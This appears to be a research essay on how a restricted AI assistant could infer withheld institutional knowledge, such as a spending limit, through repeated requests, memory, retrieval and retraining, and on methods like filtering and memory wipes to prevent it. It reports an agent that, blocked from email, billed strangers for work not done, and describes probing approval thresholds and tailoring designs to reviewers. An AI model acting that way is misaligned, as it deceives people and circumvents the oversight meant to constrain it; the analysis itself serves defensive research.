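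| Request | Price | Answer | Possible limits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £51,300 | Refused | 512 |
| 2 | £25,700 | Approved | 256 |
| 3 | £38,500 | Approved | 128 |
| 4 | £44,900 | Approved | 64 |
| 5 | £48,100 | Approved | 32 |
| 6 | £49,700 | Approved | 16 |
| 7 | £50,500 | Refused | 8 |
| 8 | £50,100 | Refused | 4 |
| 9 | £49,900 | Approved | 2 |
| 10 | £50,000 | Approved | 1 |

Each answer halves the number of possible limits, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so ten requests are enough. Nine would not always be enough, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 limits.

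An assistant that knew something about institutions would finish sooner, because committees tend to choose round numbers. If it assumed that the limit was a multiple of £5,000, it would have only 20 values to consider and need at most five requests. In this example, an assistant trained without institutional knowledge would need five more requests.

A real assistant couldn't choose its prices so freely, since the price depends on which pump the station needs. Ten requests at random prices would leave about 170 possible limits on average, a span of £17,000. Real institutions are also less tidy than this one, which changes the number of requests needed:

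| Situation | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit, reliable answers | 10 |
| One answer in ten is wrong at random | At least 19 on average |
| One answer in five is wrong at random | At least 36 on average |
| The limit moves by up to £1,500 either way each April | 10, then 5 more each year |
| Three approvers with separate limits must all agree, and the assistant sees only the final answer | 10, but these reveal only the lowest limit |
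| Three approvers with separate limits take turns, and each reply names the approver | Up to 30 |

Answers are wrong, or noisy, when they depend on something besides the price. The committee might refuse a cheap pump because a member was in a bad mood, for example. If a fraction p of the answers are wrong at random, each answer carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This comes to 0.53 bits when p is 0.1, so the ten bits that identify the limit take about 19 answers, plus a few more for high confidence. The simple halving search would find the right limit only 35% of the time, because a single wrong answer sends it to the wrong half. Submitting each request three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 75%, but would take 30 requests. Repetition doesn't help if the same committee member objects to the same supplier every time.

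The limit can also change. If the committee approves a £49,900 pump in March and refuses one at the same price in May, the assistant can't immediately tell whether the limit has fallen or the refusal was a one-off. A similar problem arises when approvers with different limits take turns and don't sign their replies, because a price between their limits will sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

Some results carry more than one bit. If the assistant can distinguish a quick approval, a slow approval, a referral and a refusal, and all four are equally likely, each result carries two bits and five requests might be enough. A delay can also reveal a second threshold, such as the price at which a purchase has to wait for the monthly meeting. If a refusal letter includes the limit, the assistant gets all ten bits at once.

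### The rule and the reason for it

The answers to ten requests show the assistant that requests for pumps above £50,000 fail, but not why. Three explanations fit those answers equally well. The limit could be the most that one manager may approve alone, the money left in this year's budget, or the engineer's own idea of a reasonable price.

The explanations lead to different predictions about the next few orders. If £50,000 is what remains in the budget, an approved order for £30,000 should reduce the limit to £20,000. If it is the manager's authority, a second order for £30,000 might be approved the same week, unless the utility has a rule against splitting purchases. An emergency replacement might be approved at any price under one explanation but not under another. The assistant could learn a lot from these cases, but they come up much less often than ordinary purchases.

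The system might also represent what it found without any institutional concepts. A budget behaves much like a tank that drains with each order and refills in April, and a spending limit is like a relief valve that opens at a set pressure. A pump designer knows both patterns. Such a model would predict most decisions correctly, but it would fail when somebody changed the rules for a reason with no counterpart in plumbing, such as an election or an auditor's complaint.

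Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument hardly depends on why the committee refuses designs above a certain price, because a system that knows the price can fit a design to its reviewers. To persuade the committee to raise its limit, the system would need to know things that a series of approvals and refusals barely reveals, such as who the members answer to.

### How memory carries an inference forward

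Approvals often take weeks, so the results of one session usually matter in a later one. The format in which those results are stored determines how the later session can use them.

| Form of memory | What the assistant might store | What a later session can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Every design, price, date and reply | Repeat the inference or test a new explanation, if it finds the right entries |
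| Summary | "Pumps above about £50,000 usually fail" | Use the conclusion, without knowing how many decisions support it |
| Extracted fact | "Approval limit: £50,000" | Look up the number quickly, even after it is out of date |
| Learned procedure | A program that swaps in a cheaper motor when the price exceeds 50,000 | Stay under the limit without any record of why |

The procedure would be the hardest to find in an audit, because it need not contain words like "committee" or "budget".

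*Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these forms on long personal conversations. Extracted facts made it easier to find the relevant part of a conversation, but by the paper's measure they lost 14.5% more of the wording of the correct answers than the original dialogue did. Extraction was also inconsistent. The software recorded the Pomodoro technique when one speaker named it, but didn't recognise it when another described working for 25 minutes and resting for five. It might similarly record that the purchase of a £48,000 pump went through but fail to recognise a spending limit.

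The memory system TriMem keeps the original dialogue, the facts extracted from it and a profile of each person. Each fact links to the passage it came from, so the system can search the facts and then read the full text. A language model writes the profiles by combining scattered facts about a person's career, personality and habits. TriMem did better than earlier memory systems on the same tests.

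The tests did not involve organisations, but the method does not depend on who the people are. If the software were connected to a utility's correspondence, it could compile a profile of R. Marsh, who approves the pumps, including the objections Marsh tends to raise. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid this sort of model of a reviewer, but ordinary memory software would build one without anyone asking for it.

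### Agents that edit their own memory

In the designs above, fixed software decides what to store, but an agent can also revise its own memory after seeing how well it did. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking*, Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues (2026) used two language-model agents with fixed weights. The first attempted a batch of tasks using a database of notes. The second read the attempts and the feedback, then added, rewrote or deleted notes before the next batch.

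Feedback often shows that an answer is wrong without supplying the information needed to correct it. For example, a refusal marked "not compliant with standing orders" does not help an assistant that has never seen those orders. Earlier systems could only rearrange information the model already had, so the researchers gave the second agent Wikipedia search and a web browser.

At first, web access made the agent's notes less helpful. On translation into five languages that the model handled poorly, notes written without web access raised the average score from 26.3 to 31.1, while notes written with it raised the score to only 29.7. In one case, an edit of about 200 tokens ruined the translations, and the agent kept adding and deleting material without removing the problem. The researchers then had the agent keep several versions of its notes, test each on a separate set of examples, and discard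 the worse ones. After this change, notes written with web access raised the average to 34.5.

The agent needed only 128 practice examples, plus 64 more for choosing between versions. In one language, 32 practice examples worked nearly as well. A large utility might make that many purchasing decisions in a year or two, though it would not have reference answers to check them against. The notes also helped a newer model that had not helped write them, raising its score in one language from 42.8 to 52.1. So replacing the pump-design assistant with a newly filtered model would not remove institutional knowledge if the new model was given the old one's notes.

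None of the tasks concerned institutions, and both agents ran on ordinary models with prior knowledge of standing orders. A domain-restricted system might not search for them unprompted, but a refusal that names the document gives even that system a search term.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The best evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules from results comes from puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. The designers left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and things that pursue goals. Automated checks required random play to fail on every level after the first, even with a million moves.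 Players score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people.

People can solve all the games, but leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. The later scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Claude Fable 5.2's adapted score comes from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't name the set-up, but the table's scores for the other three models match their adapted scores.

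| Model | Released | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in the adapted set-up. It kept notes on the rules of each game in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. When the researchers let it write code, it built its own tools. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added programs for combat and moving patrols as it met them, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. An agent could build a model of a purchasing process in much the same way, starting with the price limit and adding exceptions as it found them.

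The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. Its win is a strong argument for using raw logs as memory, so a developer who wants to limit learning probably has reason to worry about them.

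These results carry over to institutions only in part. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and nothing changes while the player thinks. Some games include an undo button. A committee gives inconsistent answers, changes its rules, and may remember a bad proposal. Institutions also allow fewer attempts, since a player can make hundreds of moves in an afternoon but a utility may buy only a few pumps a month.

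The models may also have relied on knowledge from their training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in March that models reason well only in domains that their training covers, which would be good news for developers of restricted systems. The later scores count against this, although companies may have trained their models on similar games in the meantime. The paper suggested that something similar may have happened with two earlier versions of the test, because a Google model had used the correct colour code for the puzzles without being told it.

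Smaller and cheaper models still do badly. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, both from October. If a domain-restricted system is closer to these in ability, it may learn little from a few dozen results. But inferring a rule doesn't always require broad knowledge. According to Faisal, a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of pictures.

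### Agents that run businesses

Experiments in which agents run businesses come closer to learning from institutions, because suppliers, customers and officials provide the feedback. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, has run several, including Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending-machine business. In 2025 it helped Anthropic run Project Vend, which put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days.

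In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered too much bread or ordered it too late. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the agent made these mistakes because it forgot past orders once they dropped out of its limited context window. By May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

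The latest models have not made money either. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of them each started five online businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One of the other businesses, which offered funeral programmes within a day, made two sales and lost $503.

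Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven models each received $300 and a computer and earned nothing in 72 hours. When its email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many emails, it responded by switching to a payment company's invoicing service and billing strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The operators voided the invoices.

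These experiments can't show how much of the agents' behaviour came from experience, because no comparison model lacked the relevant prior knowledge. Qwen, for example, changed its method after learning from the block that one route was closed, but it had presumably already learned in training what an invoice is and that people sometimes pay them. The café agent likewise did not have to discover that outdoor seating needs a permit.

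The losses don't show that agents are slow to learn, either. Three days is a short time to learn a market, and a business with no sales gets almost no feedback from customers. Some agents also barely tried, and Bottleneck Labs reports that one chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row. A fairer test would put models with and without institutional training in a simulated organisation with invented approval rules, and count how many requests each needed to learn the rules.

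### Limiting memory and feedback

Wiping the memory after each task, as Drexler proposed, would make the assistant start again with all 1,024 possible limits. This works well when a session ends before the decision arrives, but much less well if the assistant gets ten quick answers within one session.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that a model can perform much worse when it loses its earlier reasoning and messages. The official set-up deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. But a model can still learn after losing part of its history, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%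 with only its own notes. A developer who deleted the pump-design assistant's reasoning but let it keep notes could therefore make it perform much worse and still fail to keep the budget limit secret.

A complete wipe would also delete useful engineering lessons, such as how quickly seals wear out in the sandy water at Mill Lane. The utility could keep the engineering results and delete the approvals, but a person or another model would have to sort them, and some results, such as "cheaper seal accepted", belong in both groups. Even after a wipe, the assistant can recover much of the deleted information from old designs in the utility's files if it can see which ones the utility built and what they cost. The wipe also achieves little if the developer later trains the assistant on archived results.

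A fixed-length session restricts how many answers the assistant can use before a wipe, so its length is better measured in answers than in hours. Five reliable answers would narrow the limit to 32 possible values, a span of £3,200, which is precise enough for most purchases. Two answers would leave a span of £25,600, and a complicated design may need more than two rounds of comments before it works.

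The assistant learns less from coarser feedback. Replacing a letter of explanation with a plain refusal cuts the information from as much as ten bits to one. The assistant then doesn't know whether to change the price, the supplier or the noise level, and may need several designs to find out. If the utility returned only engineering results, such as flow and vibration, the assistant would never learn whether anyone approved the design, and would keep making the same mistakes. If half of its designs cost too much, the engineers would need an average of two designs to get one they could buy, however long they used the system.

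Delayed answers are just as informative, but if each one takes a month and the assistant waits for it before choosing the next price, finding the limit takes ten months instead of ten days. The delay could still be worthwhile protection if the limit changes every April, because the assistant would have little time to use what it had learned. But feedback on engineering mistakes would also be delayed unless the utility separated it from the approvals, and a design fault could go into several stations before the assistant heard about the first.

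Batching prevents the assistant from using one answer to choose the next request. If it submits ten designs at once, the best it can do is spread their prices evenly, which divides the range into 11 parts and leaves about 93 possible limits. Finding the exact limit would take three batches, or up to 30 designs. Reporting only how many of the ten passed would reveal just as much, because under a simple price limit the ones that passed must be the cheapest. Batching mainly burdens the engineers, who have to commission several designs before learning whether any is acceptable.

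The restrictions have the most effect when combined. If the utility wipes the assistant's memory every week and takes a month to decide on a proposal, the assistant has forgotten the proposal by the time the decision arrives, so it learns nothing about the budget limit from approvals. But after a few refusals, the engineers will probably start asking for pumps under £50,000, which puts the limit into the assistant's instructions.

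## How further training puts withheld knowledge back

When an engineer asks for a pump under £50,000, the limit enters the assistant's context and disappears when the session ends. If the developer later trains the assistant on a year of such requests, the limit can become part of the weights, where clearing the context or wiping the memory won't remove it.

### What training changes that reading does not

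Fine-tuning works in the same way as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows. The software shows the model some text and measures how badly it predicts each next token. This error, called the loss, is the average of

−log P(next token | text so far)

The software then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

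The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased, and each training step uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. After many steps, the model assigns high probability to text like its training text, even when none of that text is in the context.

An operator can check whether the assistant has seen the committee's minutes by searching its context. If the assistant learned a price limit through fine-tuning, it could keep its designs under £50,000 even in a session where no document mentions money, and nobody could find that limit by reading through its billions of weights.

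Training can also supply missing concepts, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents a word, while a definition in the context has to build on ideas the model already has. The small models that failed at sums with zero learned to handle zero through fine-tuning on tens or hundreds of examples. But fine-tuning is a slow way to teach a single fact. A model can use an approver's name as soon as a letter containing it is in the context, but training on that letter among thousands of other documents may barely change the weights.

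### Who retrains a deployed model

Someone may deliberately fine-tune a model to restore the withheld knowledge. This could be an attacker who has downloaded the weights, or a utility that wants proposals its committee will accept.

With a customer fine-tuning service, the developer keeps the model's weights and trains a private version on examples the customer uploads. A utility may only want better pumps, but its examples will probably include cover letters, prices and the names of approvers. The developer can at least inspect the upload before training on it.

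In continual learning, the developer regularly retrains the model on records of how it was used. Nobody has to select individual documents, so institutional knowledge can return unintentionally. The developer might also train the model to favour designs that the utility approved, which would reward it for tailoring its work to its reviewers.

Most measurements involve deliberate fine-tuning, because researchers want to know how long a safeguard would withstand an attack. They withhold biology or medicine from a model's training data, then measure how much text on that subject the model must train on to match a model trained on unfiltered data.

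### How much retraining each method withstands

Unlearning after training is the least durable method. Researchers usually test a version called RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern and is designed to preserve its activity on everything else. Much of the knowledge appears to survive unlearning, since a little further training brings it back.

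Circuit breaking, which also disrupts internal activity, can fail even when nobody is trying to undo it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with little connection to the withheld biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The models trained on filtered data still did no better on the biology questions after about 12,000 training steps.

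Document filtering lasts longer because the model has much less to recover. But filtering misses fragments of a subject inside documents about something else, and models can learn from those fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

Their method, token filtering, removes the fragments and keeps the rest of each document. To label examples for training a smaller model, they used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into features people can describe. They marked a word as medical when it strongly activated at least two medical features. They also marked neighbouring words with weaker signs, so that the label covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". The smaller model then labelled the full training set.

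Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model reads the medical words but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also keeps the model from reading them, by replacing them with a placeholder. Removal had a much larger effect. After removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

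In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined a model's knowledge of one subject to weights that the developer can later delete. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off during training so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change any weight. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

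This method works well even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights hold some of a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mainly those weights. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. Training the Wikipedia version took about 5% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

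In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on medical documents with the sign of the update reversed, which made the model worse at predicting them. This required about 2% more compute. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and found that suppression was harder to undo in larger models. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the smallest suppressed model needed 3 times as much medical text as its filtered-only counterpart, and the largest needed 20 times as much.

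The table shows how much text on the withheld subject each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. Rathi and Radford reported ratios, so their column gives amounts relative to unlearning.

| Method | Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens | 1 | 0.15 million tokens, on top of filtering |
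| Document filtering | 85 to 92 million | 1.5 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | Not tested | 3 with masking, 13 with removal | 0.23 million, with removal |
| Removable weights | 92 million | Not tested | Not tested |
| Suppression during pretraining | Not tested | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Studies rank the methods fairly consistently. Methods that act during pretraining generally withstand further training longer than unlearning does, and token filtering withstands it longer than document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's unlearned model did slightly better than their filtered one only because they had filtered the unlearned model's training data first. But the absolute numbers don't agree at all, and a developer who needs to know how much retraining is safe can't rely on the rankings alone.

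### Fifty passages or 300 million tokens

The widest disagreement, between *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER*, is over how much training restores withheld knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens, two passes through 24,453 documents about the withheld biology, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, about fifty passages of 2,048 tokens each.

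| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion | 254 million |
| Pretraining text | 550 billion tokens | About 21 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Withheld subject | Weapons-related biology | Medicine | Biology |
| Text filtered out | 8% to 9% of documents | 20% of tokens | 3.7% of tokens in the weaker version |
| Measure | Accuracy on questions | Loss on medical research papers | Loss on Wikipedia articles about biology |
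| Training needed to catch up | More than 305 million tokens | 0.10 million | 85 million |

Most of the conflict probably comes from differences in what the studies measured. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the subject, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next word of a research paper. Much of that prediction depends on the layout and recurring phrases of papers. A model can learn a good deal about these from fifty passages, even though the passages can't contain much medicine.

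Glarou and Jaggi checked this by testing their three smaller models on medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 521 million parameters gave each token of a correct answer, on average, about a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. Once the two models predicted medical papers equally well, the ratio was about a fifth. Fine-tuning had taught the filtered model nothing measurable about the answers. The two smaller filtered models showed the same pattern.

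The filtered models also started close to the unfiltered model. The largest filtered model's initial loss on medical papers was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, which means that it gave the correct next token about 81% as much probability on average. The suppressed model's initial loss was 8.04 higher. The unfiltered model's loss was also fairly easy to match, because that model had learned from educational web pages and had not had the same training on research papers.

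The measure can't explain everything, because Shilov and colleagues also used loss and still found that a filtered model needed 85 million tokens of further training to catch up with an unfiltered one. The unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, and they tested it on more articles of that kind. Both models had already learned the style of Wikipedia articles, so the filtered one had to learn the biology. It needed more than half as many tokens as the filter had removed, since the original data contained about 137 million tokens of biology.

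Training settings probably matter too. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the settings that restored each model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout. An attacker who also searched for the best settings might therefore have needed less text than the *Deep Ignorance* result suggests.

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. In *DETER*, the larger filtered models caught up after training on slightly less text than the smallest needed, so if that trend held, O'Brien and colleagues' bigger models should have recovered quickly. A weak filter doesn't explain the fast recovery either, because Glarou and Jaggi removed a larger share of the text than O'Brien and colleagues did. The subject may play a part, because medicine appears in many more ordinary documents than weapons biology does, but no experiment has varied the subject while holding everything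 else constant.

A filtered model can therefore learn to imitate the style of a subject's literature long before it learns the facts in it. The *Deep Ignorance* figure is the better guide for specialist facts. A few dozen approval letters might be enough to teach the pump-design assistant how such letters are written, but far too few to teach it procurement law.

The results for suppression also need careful interpretation. When the suppressed model with 521 million parameters caught up at predicting medical papers, it still did worse on the questions than the filtered model had at the same point, despite training on 13 times as much medical text. Its performance on general questions had also fallen. When Glarou and Jaggi trained their two largest suppressed models for longer, those models resisted relearning no better than models with token filtering, as measured by the questions. Suppression's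 twentyfold advantage is mainly in how long the model stays bad at predicting medical prose.

### Teaching a model from 1930 to repair software

The vintage model talkie-1930 is a different test because its training text predates computer programming. Given examples in its context, it could only write one-line Python programs or make small changes to the examples. In May 2026, a developer with the username ricdomolm released *talkie-1930-coder*, a version fine-tuned on 100,000 trajectories (step-by-step records of an AI agent working on a software problem).

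The test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent tries to fix real bugs in existing programs. In five runs of 446 tasks each, the model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16, an average of 4.48%. The developer gave the same training to a twin model that had learned from the modern web. ricdomolm reports in *talkie-web-coder* that the twin solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three runs, an average of 5.75%.

The small gap between the 1930 model and its web-trained twin is weak evidence that fine-tuning almost erased the difference between them. Both models did badly, and a test this hard leaves little room for the twin's advantage to show. The twin had seen plenty of Python before fine-tuning and still failed more than nine tasks in ten. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the averages differ by fewer than six tasks and the two models' runs overlap.

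Modern models do much better on similar sets of tasks. *mini-coder* describes two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that solved 18.6% and 26.8% after training on 400,000 trajectories of the same kind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 74.2% in a comparison published in *SWE-TRACE* (2026). The web-trained twin was not missing a century of text, so something else must have held it back, perhaps the quality of its original training or the smaller number of trajectories.

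The result does show that weight updates can give a model a working skill in a subject it had hardly been trained on. The model repaired only about 20 programs, but each repair required finding the fault in somebody else's code, which takes more than copying an example. The training also took a lot of text. The *mini-coder* trajectories came to about 5.5 billion tokens, so 100,000 trajectories of similar length would be about 1.4 billion, over four times what O'Brien and colleagues used. A utility's correspondence would contain far less text.

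### Whether institutions would be easier to put back

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge from a few documents. If so, it would leave many general ideas about institutions in place, and fine-tuning would only have to add to concepts the model already partly had.

The boundary between a subject and the institutions around it is also hard to draw. Glarou and Jaggi did not count documents on healthcare policy and administration as medicine, so the classifier in their medical filter had to separate the two. A filter for institutions would have to do the reverse in every field. In a pump maintenance manual, it would have to remove the contractor's duties and keep the instructions for changing a seal.

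Specific facts have to be restored separately, because knowing who approves pumps at Mill Lane doesn't help a model predict who approves them in another town. Restoring thousands of such facts means training on thousands of records. The facts about a single client are much easier to restore, because the client's own files repeat them often. If R. Marsh signs 500 letters in a year, a model trained on those letters has 500 chances to learn the name.

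Suppose the utility uploads 1,000 letters of 500 tokens each, or half a million tokens in total. The largest filtered model in *DETER* needed only a fifth as many to catch up on medical prose, but in *Deep Ignorance* about 600 times as many failed to restore the withheld biology. The letters would probably teach the assistant the utility's style, its approvers and its usual prices, but they would be unlikely to teach it how public spending works in general unless the filter had already left most of that in.

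The difficulty of obtaining training text also protects withheld knowledge of biology far more than knowledge of institutions. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a shortage of good training text could hold attackers back, and note that the biology dataset and its questions were part of a project that cost over $200,000. Governments, however, publish laws, budgets and tender notices for free. At roughly four characters per token, the 256 gigabytes in *Pile of Law* is about 200 times as much text as the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning used.

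The result on harmless fine-tuning doesn't carry over to domain-restricted systems either. Training on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models ignorant of weapons biology because few of the articles discuss it. But many discuss companies, elections and court cases, so an ordinary collection of good prose would train a domain-restricted system on the subject withheld from it.

These arguments suggest that general institutional knowledge would return faster than specialist biology, and that one organisation's details would return faster still if the model were trained on its records. No published experiment appears to have measured either. The labelling results from Shilov and colleagues offer some hope that scattered knowledge can be withheld, since the weights they reserved for one subject also absorbed unlabelled text about it. But that subject made up under 4% of the data, and an assistant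 may need many of the ideas in institutional knowledge to understand its engineering instructions.

### Restricting updates to the weights

Freezing the weights is the simplest protection. The developer releases one version, records a digital fingerprint of the file, and checks that every running copy still matches it. The freeze has to cover adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a fine-tuning service can train and attach without changing the original file. It should also cover the embedding model, since a utility might retrain that to improve its document search. Once customers have their own copies of the weights, the developer can no longer enforce the freeze.

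A frozen assistant's weights don't change with experience, so they can't absorb the lesson that seals wear out quickly in the sandy water at Mill Lane. The utility can put that lesson in a document instead, which takes up space in the context but is easy to inspect and delete. The developer loses little by freezing the weights if an engineer can write the missing facts down in a page. A new skill, such as designing an unfamiliar kind of impeller, may need further training.

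If the developer allows updates, somebody has to screen the data. Glarou and Jaggi set their medical filter to catch 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. Suppose a screen for institutional text worked equally well on 10,000 utility documents, 1,000 of them about institutions. It would remove 990 of the institutional documents and miss 10, but it would also remove 1,210 engineering documents. Token filtering might save many of those engineering documents by hiding a letterhead and keeping the vibration readings below it.

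The choice of training examples can reveal withheld knowledge that even a perfect word filter would miss. If the training set contains only designs that the utility approved, every pump in it costs less than £50,000. The assistant could learn to propose pumps of similar size and quality even though no document mentions a price. The developer could avoid this by choosing designs by their test-bench results, including good ones that the committee refused.

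Retesting a model after every update catches some of what screening misses. The developer should ask it questions about institutions, because the *DETER* results show that loss on a sample of official prose can recover without the knowledge coming back. A model that depends on circuit breaking needs retesting even when the new data is clean, since training on unrelated text can disable the circuit breaking.

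A model that receives small updates needs to be compared with its original release as well as its previous version. On 1,000 four-choice questions, a model that guesses will score about 25%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If each monthly update raised the score by one point, no comparison between consecutive versions could distinguish the gain from chance, but after a year the score would be 12 points higher than at release.

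When a test reveals a problem, the developer can return to the last version that passed. This does not fully fix the problem if the newer version has already written designs or notes that the developer will use as training data, because its preferences can survive in them.

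## What runtime knowledge costs compared with trained knowledge

A developer who freezes the assistant's weights leaves it to pick up every institutional fact at runtime. An ordinary model can recall many of these facts without a search. The two kinds of knowledge differ in five ways:

| | In the weights | Fetched at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Time and money per use | Almost none, after an expensive training run | A search, plus the text the model has to read |
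| Space in the context | None | From a few words to several pages per fact |
| Errors | The model may misremember a fact or recall an old version | The search may miss the right page, or the model may misread it |
| Knowing what to ask | A fact can come to bear without a question | Something has to trigger a search |
| Combining many facts | The model can draw on several without collecting them first | The facts usually have to be in the context together |

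### What retrieval adds to what a model has learned

Developers usually train a model on all the suitable text they have. They could instead hold some of it back as a store for the model to search. To compare the two uses, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave the models stores of different sizes and supplied five passages with each question. This formula fitted the results well:

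loss with retrieval = loss without it − C × N^(−δ) × (D ÷ N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each test. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more from retrieval, and if ζ is positive, models with fewer training tokens per parameter gain more.

The signs of both constants depend on what the loss measures. Both were positive on seven of nine tests when it measured how much probability a model gave the right answer, but negative on all six tests that allowed a stable fit when it measured the share of wrong choices. So a passage raised the right answer's probability most in small, lightly trained models, but improved choices most in larger, better-trained ones. A pump-design assistant with extensive engineering training might resemble the larger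 models in general skill and the lightly trained ones in its knowledge of institutions. The experiment can't show which resemblance would matter more.

Singh and colleagues also compared stores of new documents with stores of documents the model had already seen in training. In models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the documents already seen gave 72% to 92% of the median gain from the new ones, so most of the benefit came from making training material available again.

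The pump-design assistant can't get this benefit for procurement law, because it was never trained on any. Results from ordinary models may therefore overstate how much retrieval would help it, since reminding a model of something is easier than teaching it. New documents helped more than familiar ones, especially in models with little training. But the new documents came from the same web collection as the familiar ones, so the models had probably encountered most of the subjects elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues removed a subject from the training data, and their filtered models nearly matched the unfiltered one when given the right abstract. Retrieval therefore seems to work almost as well for a new subject as for a familiar one, at least for simple look-ups.

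Retrieval was a poor substitute for training when models had fewer than about five training tokens per parameter. Above that level, each token in the retrieval store could replace several training tokens. Nobody appears to have tested whether a similar threshold applies to individual subjects. If it does, a model with no training on institutions would be below it.

Retrieval used little computing power compared with training. For the largest model, answering a million questions with retrieval added about 2.2% to the computing power used for its longest training run, and indexing the largest store added a one-time 24%.

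### Small models that look things up

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), in which the Russian technology company Yandex describes its latest open model, reports that a smaller model with search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger one without it. Yandex still trains its models on as many facts as it can, because complex requests may need several searches, which take time and fill the context with irrelevant text. Yandex also found that knowing a subject helps a model write good search queries.

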